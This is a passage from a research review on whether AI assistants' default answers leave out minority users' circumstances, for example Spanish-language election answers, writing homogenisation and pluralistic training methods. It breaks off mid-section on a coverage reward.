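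The interviews can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers recruited mostly through universities and social media, and participants read stories chosen for them rather than answers to their own questions. The interviewer also asked whether each story could be offensive or harmful, which encourages participants to criticize it. Participants trusted ChatGPT less after the interviews, but the researchers can't tell whether this was because they had thought harder about the answers or because they wanted to please the interviewer. Non-binary participants rated its competence higher than women did, although both groups trusted its ethics less than men did.

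### Black and disabled users

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied AI writing help by interviewing 13 Black Americans and watching them use ChatGPT and the editing features in Google Docs. The tools failed to recognise names and expressions common among Black Americans, and participants found the corrections hurtful and alienating. One phrase from the interviews was "it wasn't built for us". Many participants still valued the tools for making their writing look more professional.

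Participants were also uncomfortable when a tool imitated African American Vernacular English, because it seemed to make assumptions about them. *Finding A Voice* (2025) similarly found that text chatbots that used African American English were rated no higher than those that used standard English, even by people who speak African American English, though users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. The raters judged other people's conversations, so they might have felt differently about a chatbot that addressed them.

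Basoah and colleagues recruited partly through the lead researcher's social media and group chats. Of the 172 people who answered the screening survey, 71 qualified and 13 completed the study, all of them under 45. Participants had to have used such tools before, which makes sense for a study of users' experience but probably misses people who tried the tools once and gave up.

Disabled people also report both relying on AI assistants and being irritated by them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews earlier interviews, focus groups and researchers' accounts of their own use. Some blind users called ChatGPT and image-description tools "the king of knowledge", and some autistic workers described a language model as the only thing they could trust for help with communication. But disabled participants in one set of focus groups found models' answers subtly offensive and reductive,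 and those in another study found models' explanations of prejudice against disabled people cold and condescending. The people most irritated by an assistant's assumptions may therefore be among those who get the most from it, and their continued use is poor evidence that its answers fit them.

### Switching to English, or giving up

Some users put work into getting a better answer. The disability review describes neurodivergent "power users" who build elaborate prompting routines. A participant in Gaba and colleagues' study repeatedly told ChatGPT that it was wrong, but it kept apologising and giving the same answer.

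Switching languages is another workaround. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 people in more than 22 countries. About 83 percent had a primary language other than English. Of these, 89.5 percent, or about 60 people, had switched to another language when using AI, usually English. They did so mainly because they expected better answers. One respondent could not find out in Kajkavian, a Croatian dialect, whether the number eleven tram was running. They got correct answers in English about a Toronto metro line, even when they used its nicknames.

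Respondents also named tasks they would like to use AI for but didn't, because it lacked cultural awareness. The most common were creative writing, translation and writing messages. 38 percent scored AI's understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10, and 63 percent said it had violated their cultural norms at least once.

Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It recruited volunteers for the survey through social media and research communities, and people who have had bad experiences are more likely to answer a survey about cultural awareness. Half of the respondents worked in technology or engineering, and some came from Western countries such as Germany. Cohere reports that 67 percent expressed "moderate to strong" agreement that AI would further marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but that figure includes everyone who chose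 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which many people would read as neutral. The survey is useful for its examples and workarounds, but its percentages can't be generalised to all users.

All these reports are limited to what users notice. Most of Gaba and colleagues' participants could recognise a wrong answer when they already knew the subject. But a reader who doesn't know that a Lyme rash can look like a bruise has no reason to object when an answer leaves this out. Users' reports are therefore more useful for identifying insulting descriptions than missing information.

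### Writing that moves towards the suggestion

Experiments can detect changes that users may not notice. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing a key.

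The prompt to GPT-4o specified no country. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian. Indians accepted 25 percent of the suggestions they saw, and Americans accepted 19 percent. The model wrote about half of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 percent of the text in the Americans' essays.

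The researchers measured style by comparing embeddings of whole essays. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 means identical. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, which is between small and medium by the usual conventions.

Similarity between the two groups' essays doesn't show which group changed its writing, so the researchers compared each group's essays written with suggestions to the other group's essays written without them. Suggestions moved Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing towards Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the first is nearly twice the second.

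The emails are the clearest sign that the change went beyond mentions of food and festivals. A simple classifier could identify the writer's country from an unaided email 82.9 percent of the time, but only 60 percent when the writer had seen suggestions. In the group with suggestions, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts for writers from both countries.

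Some cultural detail also seems to have disappeared. In the researchers' examples, an Indian writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while an essay written with suggestions focused on gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". An essay on biryani written without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with them described its "rich flavors and spices". These are selected pairs by different people, so they are more useful as illustrations of the change than as measurements of it.

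The evidence that suggestions changed what people chose to write about is weak. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, while none of those without suggestions did. Almost the same share of Indians chose Christmas as their festival with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). Indian public figures fell from 54 to 44 percent of choices, but with groups this small, that could easily be chance.

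Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Indians had to edit the suggestions more often than Americans, in 63.5 percent of tasks against 59.4 percent. Their test treats 100 resamplings of the same essays as new data, which makes a small gap look certain. Each group's percentage varied by more than 4 points between resamplings, so the difference could be due to chance. The suggestions cut the average time per task by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans.

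### Japanese and American emails

Western users also move towards the style an AI suggests. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three difficult emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect and apologetic in the other. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and soft requests, per 100 words. Unaided Japanese emails contained more of these markers than unaided American ones.

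| Change in markers per 100 words, compared with the unaided email | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Each group's style changed most when the draft's style was unlike its own. This is partly to be expected, because 87 to 95 percent of the words in the average final email came from the draft. Suppose Japanese emails normally had 10 markers per 100 words and American ones had 5, and everyone submitted a draft with 5 without editing it. The Japanese emails would lose 5 markers per 100 words and the American ones would lose none, even though both groups accepted the draft equally. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people keep most of a draft that doesn't sound like them, but weaker evidence that mismatched drafts have any special influence.

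The study also does not show how far ordinary drafts would move people. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts for the greatest possible contrast and translated them, so Japanese participants could receive a draft that a model had written in response to an English prompt. The same models averaged 10.48 markers per draft when prompted in Japanese and 7.75 when prompted in English, so they already adjust somewhat to the language of the request. The main results also leave out people who did not generate both drafts. That excluded 36 percent of American participants and 3 percent of Japanese participants, and some of the Americans who used neither draft said they wanted to express how they really felt.

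People may rely less on a model if they first learn what values it favours. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting a model's values to Indian and American users. Only a plain description of the values, given before the writing began, clearly reduced reliance.

### Less variety than a web search

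An assistant that replaces a search engine might also narrow what people read. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 systems with Google on 155 topics. The systems were OpenAI models up to GPT-5 and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The topics included general subjects, such as nuclear weapons, as well as historical events and public figures from 12 countries.

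The researchers put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to every system, such as a request for an essay. Software split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and grouped claims that meant the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of claims in group i, then:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The score is the number of equally common claims that would have the same variety. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one makes up 70 percent of the total and the other three 10 percent each, the score is about 2.6. Repeating the most common claim therefore lowers the score even if the rarer ones still appear.

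The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. Search was about 19 percent more varied than GPT-5, which the researchers consider a minimum because of how they matched the samples. Newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen. Giving the models passages from web pages also raised their scores considerably, most of all on topics where the search results were varied.

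A high score isn't always good, because Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. A model that makes different mistakes each time could also score high. This may partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, though the researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves. The comparison also pools 200 answers and 40 web pages, far more than most people would read on one topic, so it doesn't show that a person who reads one answer learns less than a person who opens the first search result.

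In a second comparison, the researchers matched the models' claims about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. Claims from the English article were better represented for five countries, and there was no clear difference for the other three. Some of this is to be expected because the requests were in English. Still, a reader who asks in English about another country's history is more likely to get the account that English speakers have written.

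### Election answers in English and Spanish

Questions about how to vote have answers that researchers can check, including details that a short reply is likely to omit. In June 2026, months before the US midterm elections, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies threats to democracy, tested six models that could search the web. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes the 2,400 answers. For each of ten states, the researchers asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on disputed claims, in both English and Spanish.

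Analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against a reference they had compiled from official sources. They judged 71 percent of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55 percent of the Spanish ones.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English (%) | In Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | under 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
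| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

About two thirds of the gap came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Outdated or false answers were also more common in Spanish (18 percent) than in English (12 percent). When asked in Spanish whether people could vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 42 percent of the time, 35 points less often than in English. The gap almost vanished on the leading questions, where the models rejected the disputed claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, so a test of misinformation alone would have missed most of the problem.

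The cause of the gap is uncertain. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity doesn't explain it. The report attributes it mainly to omission rather than missing knowledge. ISD has since relayed one researcher's suggestion that models are less precise in Spanish because fewer sources are available. Failure to search may also contribute. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were.

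Omissions affected English speakers too, particularly those in less common situations. Some answers did not mention that a voter without the required identification could cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have checked the voter's eligibility. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four identifying digits on the ballot, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers, so they could evidently find the exception. Of 36 answers to three other questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the alternative.

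The results come from one attempt at each question, in states that ISD chose partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. GPT-5.5's 7-point gap could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all six models did worse in Spanish. The researchers reached five of the models through developers' interfaces rather than the public apps, which may have extra safeguards. ChatGPT has also changed since June. In October, after de la Fuente and colleagues had finished their test, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on voting information compiled with election officials, in several languages. That could improve its Spanish answers.

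ISD didn't follow any voters, so its audit doesn't show whether anyone lost the chance to vote. A voter who got an incomplete answer might check an official website, ask a relative or miss the deadline. None of the studies described here measures harm from omission in real conversations. The writing experiments come closest to showing an effect on people because they record what participants did with the text, but the emails weren't sent to participants' bosses.

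## What a default answer should do

Judging whether an omission is a fault requires a standard for what the answer should contain. A developer could have an assistant answer for the most likely reader, give each view space in proportion to its support, or give every reasonable view equal space. The assistant could also ask users about themselves, or include a minority's case whenever leaving it out would seriously harm those readers. Each approach works well for some questions and badly for others.

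### The likeliest reader

Answering for the most likely reader keeps answers short and fits more people than any other single guess would. It works well when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to spot. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, includes an example (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. A reader in Minnesota would notice the mistake even without the reminder. A reader with a bruise-like Lyme rash can't tell that a description of a red ring is incomplete, so the same policy is much riskier in that case.

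The most likely reader also depends on the question. Most people don't have tightly coiled hair, but most people who ask how to wash it probably do. An assistant that pictured the average person would get this wrong. Even a correct guess about who is asking doesn't show how much other readers lose when the answer doesn't fit them.

### Dividing the space between views

For topics with several perspectives, the 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to present the strongest arguments for each significant position and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These criteria can conflict, since a popular belief may have little evidence behind it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 first edition, objects to allocating attention by popular opinion and argues for separating facts from values. Attention would then depend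 on evidence for factual questions and on acceptance only for questions of value. A developer would still have to choose whether to measure acceptance among Americans, among the assistant's users or across the world.

Allocating space in proportion to support also leaves too little room for small groups. In a 200-word answer, a view with 5 percent support gets ten words, enough to name it but not to explain why anyone holds it. The rule works even less well for readers' circumstances than for opinions, because a sentence on how a rash looks on dark skin takes the same number of words whether it applies to one reader in ten or one in a hundred.

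Equal space would give a small group room for its argument, but each view's share depends on how someone counts the views. If two views each get half of an answer and an editor then splits one into two versions, the other drops to a third, even though nobody has changed their mind. Readers may also take equal space as a sign of equal support. On questions of value, the answer can prevent this by stating roughly how common each view is. But on a settled question of fact, a false claim that gets half the answer will look more credible than it is, even if the answer includes how popular the claim is.

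### Asking the user

An assistant can ask instead of guessing. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually the model should attempt an answer and state its assumptions. It should ask first if the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the request is too unclear. For example, a user who asks for the roster of "the giants" could mean a team in San Francisco, New York or Tokyo, so the model should ask which one unless it already knows which team the user supports.

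Clarifying questions help most when the possible answers are long and have little in common, as with tax advice for different countries. They work poorly for the rash, because every user would have to report their skin colour before getting any help, and some would reasonably wonder why the assistant was asking. Including one sentence that covers darker skin is quicker and doesn't require anyone to reveal anything. Asking also works only if the model detects that a detail is missing, and a model that leaves dark skin out of its answers may well fail to ask about it.

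### What an extra sentence costs

The remaining standard compares what a sentence costs everyone who reads it with what its absence costs the people who need it. Let c be the cost to each reader of an extra sentence, q the share of readers to whom it applies, and L the loss to each of those readers if it is missing. Adding the sentence lowers the average cost when:

q × L > c

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A hundred people read the same answer, and it fits 82 of them. Ten share a circumstance that the answer leaves out, and the other eight each have a different, rarer one that it also leaves out. A reader whose circumstance is left out loses 50 points. Every reader loses 1 point for each extra sentence, because reading it takes time and attention.

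| Sentences added | Cost to each of the 82 | Cost to each of the ten | Cost to each of the eight | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 9 |
| One, for the ten | 1 | 1 | 51 | 5 |
| Nine, covering all 18 people | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sixty, covering every exception anyone can think of | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first sentence saves readers an average of 5 points each and loses them 1, so it is clearly worth adding. If the ten lost only 5 points each without it, it would save an average of half a point and would not be worth adding. Each of the next eight sentences also saves an average of half a point and loses 1, so together they cancel the first sentence's net gain of 4 points.

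With 60 sentences, everyone is worse off than with none, including the people the list is meant to help, because they lose 60 points by reading it to avoid a loss of 50. A shorter list could have the same effect because readers skim. If people overlooked the sentence about their own case half the time, 26 sentences would be enough.

How many sentences to add depends on what the developer considers fair. Adding one sentence gives the lowest average loss, but eight people still lose 51 points each. With nine added sentences, nobody loses more than 9. A developer who cares most about the worst-off reader would therefore add nine, and one who cares only about the average would add one. If developers always minimised the average, people with rare circumstances could lose out repeatedly. High stakes can still justify including them. A drug warning that applies to one reader in a hundred lowers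 the average loss if each of those readers would lose more than 100 points without it.

Some improvements don't make the answer longer. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure. The model should write "your nurse" and avoid "her". Removing an assumption like this has no downside for readers, so it is worth doing even if it affects few people. One sentence can also cover several groups. "If you can't use stairs" applies to wheelchair users, people with a broken leg and parents with a pram.

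The calculation's accuracy depends on how well developers can estimate who asks each question and how much a poor answer harms them. Those estimates will usually be least reliable for small groups, because there is less data about them.

### When the common framing is the right one

Mentioning a minority can make an answer less relevant. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 edition, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approves of a warm yes and rejects a reply that brings up marginalised communities and suggests supporting social justice causes. The rejected reply includes more perspectives, but the user wanted reassurance, and the reply implies that there is a correct way to celebrate.

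Whether an answer should include American background depends on the context of the question, as two examples about the phrase "all lives matter" show. When a user in the United States has just asked about Black lives, the model should mention that some people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. When someone asks in Korean whether all lives matter, with no such context, the model should simply agree, because adding the American background would treat an American framing as the default for a Korean speaker.

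These examples fit the cost standard, because a short yes leaves hardly anyone worse off. They don't show that a model's judgments of what is relevant are reliable in general. The same text and raters shape both those judgments and the default answer, so both may fail in the same cases.

Another objection is that including minorities will create false balance on settled facts. This would be a serious problem if every minority view deserved space, but how a rash looks on dark skin is a fact, not a minority view. Harder cases arise when people agree on the facts but not on the framing. A deaf person and a surgeon may agree about how well a cochlear implant works but disagree about whether deafness is a problem that needs treatment. An answer can report the implant's results plainly and still mention that disagreement.

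The last objection is that an assistant trying to serve minorities may guess who is asking and stereotype them. Stereotyping is a real risk even when users have stated their identity, as shown by the replies that attributed users' distress to their immigration status. But an assistant can cover minority circumstances without guessing. For example, it can describe how a rash looks on both light and dark skin, and readers can decide which description applies to them.

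### Whether any default is neutral

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) argues that there is no neutral starting point, though many of these objections treat the common answer as one and expect people to have a reason for changing it. To answer at all, a model has to select what matters in a situation, and ideas about what matters come from a culture. A model that ignores identity still makes this selection, using unstated assumptions about the person.

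Their best example is a model that helps interpret a child's behaviour. Gender affects how children express distress, how teachers and clinicians interpret it, and how readily they consider a diagnosis such as autism or ADHD. A model that disregards gender may compare every child with a pattern that fits one group better than another. It would then repeat a long-standing failure to recognise some children's conditions, and its answer would look objective.

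Dunivin and colleagues also explain why developers might prefer to ignore identity. An offensive stereotype brings immediate criticism, while the harm from an answer that leaves out a person's circumstances is spread over many people.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), argues that training leads models to favour common patterns, which moves their text towards the norms of English-speaking, better-off people in richer countries rather than towards a neutral midpoint. The review warns of a feedback loop in which people adopt the models' style and so make the common patterns more common. The writing experiments support the claim that people adopt this style, but don't show how far the loop would go.

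The argument refutes the claim that a common answer needs no justification because it simply states the facts. But some defaults are less partial than others. Referring to a nurse as "your nurse" assumes less than "her", and describing a rash on several skin colours assumes less than describing it on one. The argument also doesn't settle which assumptions are worth removing, so a developer still needs something like the cost calculation.

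Dunivin and colleagues propose a procedure instead of a fixed rule. The model should consider which identities might be relevant, explain what it is treating as important, ask for missing context, and acknowledge uncertainty and differences within groups. It should also invite correction, for example by asking users to say if the answer doesn't fit their situation. This invitation helps only people who can see what is wrong with the answer. The full procedure could be worth the time for a question about a child's diagnosis, but it would waste time on a question about boiling an egg.

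Their evidence that models could follow such a procedure comes partly from interviews with public chatbots. The chatbots often described group differences as tendencies and offered to revise their answers, but they also applied their principles inconsistently, avoided hard trade-offs and spoke generically about fairness. A chatbot's description of how it would handle identity is weak evidence of how it answers ordinary questions.

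### When every reader should get the same answer

Even if no default is neutral, giving everyone the same answer is sometimes right. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that it depends on the answer's purpose. Answers about the capital of France should all agree, because any variation is an error. Safety rules should hold however a user words a request. Stories and brainstorming benefit from variety. When a model represents people, cultures or values, sameness is a fault because it erases real differences. A developer who applied one rule everywhere would reward either false statements, by always favoring variety, or stereotypes, by always penalizing it.

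One question can involve several purposes. If a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain, Dhingra wants the model to be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses, but to offer a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy. Improving a model for one purpose can make it worse for another. For instance, safety training can make a model represent different groups less well.

This view explains why researchers can measure the same loss of variety and disagree about whether it is a problem. But the division between facts and values doesn't by itself determine whose experience an answer covers. The appearance of a rash is a matter of fact, and a model that describes it only on light skin every time is consistent but leaves out how it looks on darker skin.

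For open-ended questions, Dhingra usefully distinguishes variety between answers from variety within one answer. The table applies this distinction more widely.

| Kind of request | Should answers differ between readers who ask the same thing? | What should one answer contain? |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that is the same for everyone, such as a capital city | No | The fact |
| A fact that depends on circumstances, such as the look of a rash | No | Every case that is common or serious enough to justify the space |
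| A contested question of value | Not in the range of views | The main views and who holds them |
| A story about a doctor | Yes | One particular doctor |

The case for varying answers is clearest in fiction, because a story with one doctor can give that doctor only one background. Advice and contested questions usually need one broad answer, because most readers ask only once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

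The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

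Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. That is closer to the cost standard than a rule about the popularity of views is. A new subsection of the Model Spec explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a user wants. This could help when the assistant already has information about a user, but someone who asks a first question without giving any details still depends on the default.

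In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text and the old one "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 rules are therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, although individual rules may have changed. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2025 nurse example has the same limitation. Writing "your nurse" adds no length, so the example doesn't show when a minority's case is worth an extra sentence.

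Two of OpenAI's 2025 rules address omission directly. One forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", and the other counts deliberately withholding important information as a lie. Both rules are about intent, so neither clearly applies to a model that leaves out dark skin because its training text usually did. The rules on accuracy and unnecessary assumptions fit this case better.

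Under the 2025 edition, a model answering moral questions should generally present relevant laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without giving a verdict. But it should say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. It should also give proper cultural context for less mainstream traditions. A good answer about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, explains why communities value it and mentions criticism of some of its rulings.

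In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic relies more on explanation and judgment than on worked examples. On contested political questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not volunteer opinions. It also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, a broader aim than balance between political camps.

The constitution also describes a method that would suit default answers well. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine all the people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. Anthropic presents this mainly as a way to judge requests that could cause harm. For the rash question, Claude would imagine a hundred people asking it, including the ten with dark skin, which is equivalent to the cost calculation.

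### What the companies' tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. A model graded the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side, amplifying a user's slant, dismissing a user's view, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's test used pairs of prompts for the same kind of task, written from opposing political positions. It checked whether the model helped one side as fully as the other, whether the model acknowledged opposing arguments, and how often it refused.

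These tests can detect a model that writes a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other. They reveal much less about how well a model serves people whose needs don't match a political side. An answer about voter identification laws could present both parties' arguments equally well and never mention how someone without a birth certificate can get an identity card. Even on matters of opinion, treating two sides alike doesn't ensure that an answer covers the other views people hold, as the comparison between neutrality and coverage showed.

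Outside researchers have tested whether models follow the companies' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 prompts and had language models judge the responses of 16 models. OpenAI's models tended to do better than others at presenting varied political opinions. GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. The test predates the constitution and the current Model Spec. It also doesn't measure whether the rules are good, so a model could score perfectly while giving a small group's view only ten words.

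BBQ, a public test on which both companies have reported results, goes beyond party politics to subjects such as age, disability and religion. As Dunivin and colleagues describe it, the test compares questions that lack the information needed for an answer with versions that supply it. When the information is missing, a model scores well by answering that it can't tell, which shows that it hasn't relied on a stereotype. A model could pass every such question and still give an older or disabled reader advice that doesn't fit them.

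## Attempts to change the default and what they achieved

Researchers have tried to include more perspectives in default answers by giving raters more varied answers to choose from, rewarding models for covering more views, and changing the question before the model answers it. Each method changed what models wrote, but researchers rarely asked people whether the new answers served them better.

### Giving raters a real choice

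*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) explains why preference training often can't learn what religious users want. In its example, a person who tells an assistant "I'm struggling with a loss" may want comfort that draws on their faith, or may prefer a secular reply. Developers usually sample up to four answers independently from a model and ask a rater to pick one. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of mentioning faith, 81 percent of sets of four contain no such answer. A religious rater given one of these sets has to choose by length or tone, so the reward model learns about those instead, and recruiting more religious raters doesn't help.

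To find out how much people's preferences vary, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value scale and a balanced position. Most requests used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

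GPT-4o then placed the answers of 21 models on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, while people's choices were spread across both scales. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models match only 41 percent of human preferences, which is the share of people whose scores were at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores.

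The 41 percent figure makes the default look less popular than it was, because the calculation leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer. Participants chose that answer 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Random choice would give 25 percent. Leaving these choices out also means that a typical American's score on each scale is based on only about three answers, compared with about twenty for a model. Someone who picked at random three times would often score far from the middle, so some of the variety among people may be due to chance. The survey is good evidence that people often prefer something other than the default, but it doesn't show how many people the default serves poorly.

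To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues had a model write all four answers together and told it that they should "represent diverse values". Each new answer continues a text that already contains the earlier ones, so a religious answer makes a second religious answer less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30 to 53 percent. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect. The instruction doesn't name any of these values, so the models could evidently write such answers already.

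To test whether varied candidate answers improve training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, an existing set of conversations about values. For each prompt, they prepared three sets of candidates and had GPT-4o pick the answer that best expressed a given value. They then trained Llama models on those choices. For Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, the table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original, where 50 percent means no change.

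| Value the model should learn | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Training a model on varied answers from a single model taught every value better than training it on independent answers from 21 models. When the researchers instead put ten example choices in the prompt, the survival score was lower with the varied answers (43 percent) than with answers from the 21 models (49 percent), although they describe the advantage of varied answers as universal.

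One model trained for self-expression started counting "1, 2, 3", and others refused nearly every request or replied "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented these failures by raising β, the penalty for moving away from the original model. In their reinforcement learning runs, they often used a higher β for the independent answers than for the varied ones, which would keep the independent results closer to 50 percent. The DPO runs in the table all used the same β, so they give a fairer comparison.

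The experiment shows that a model can learn a preference once the candidates include it. But each model learned a single value, so the result doesn't establish that one default answer can suit everyone. If developers pooled religious and secular raters, the larger group's preference would still dominate unless they also altered the penalties in preference training.

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how much raters disagree about the same answers.

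The raters are still less varied than the public. They all needed some English, 69 percent of the Indian raters were men, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Smaller subsets of the data correct most of the imbalance in age, gender and ethnicity, but not in education. The researchers also told the model that wrote the standard prompts to avoid politics and physical health, which would exclude a question about a rash, for example. Raters could still raise these subjects in their own prompts.

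### Consulting several models

An assistant can also cover more views by consulting other models. In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) trained six small "community" models, three on news (left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning) and three on Reddit posts with the same split. Each one comments on the user's question, and a larger model combines the comments into one answer. Developers can add a community model without retraining the larger one.

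Another language model measured coverage by checking what share of a list of relevant values each answer reflected. Coverage rose from 19 to 36 percent for the largest Llama 2 model but fell from 17 to 15 percent for the smallest, perhaps because a small model is worse at combining comments. Five annotators also compared 100 pairs of answers. Both the annotators and GPT-4 judged the combined answers more pluralistic than answers from a model prompted for diverse views. The paper reports margins of 16.5 and 45.8 percent but is inconsistent about which belongs to the annotators and which to GPT-4.

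The combining step can remove views that the community models supply. On average, only 51 percent of their comments were reflected in the final answer. The results also depend on which communities are included. When Feng and colleagues compared the system's answers with opinion surveys from different countries, the improvement was largest for the United States (25.8 percent) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3 percent). This is to be expected, since the news and most of the Reddit posts came from the US or other Western countries. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the remaining distance from Nigerian and Kenyan opinion by a further 6.7 percent, though a single model is a crude way to represent all of Africa.

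### Rewarding coverage directly

Running seven models for every answer is slow, so Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained one small model to present several views by itself (*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*). They trained it on about 31,000 situations, such as playing video games at work when there is nothing to do, each with at least five reference views. The model first lists the views, then summarises them in a paragraph for the user.

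The reward depends on how many reference views the list matches. A small model converts each view into an embedding, and the software pairs a listed view with a reference view only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. It then removes both before looking for the next pair, so an answer can't earn credit twice for "it's illegal" and "the law forbids it". On questions with five reference views, a 3-billion-parameter model had a coverage score of 54.6 when trained with this one-to-one rule and 39.4 when trained without it.

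The total reward has three parts:

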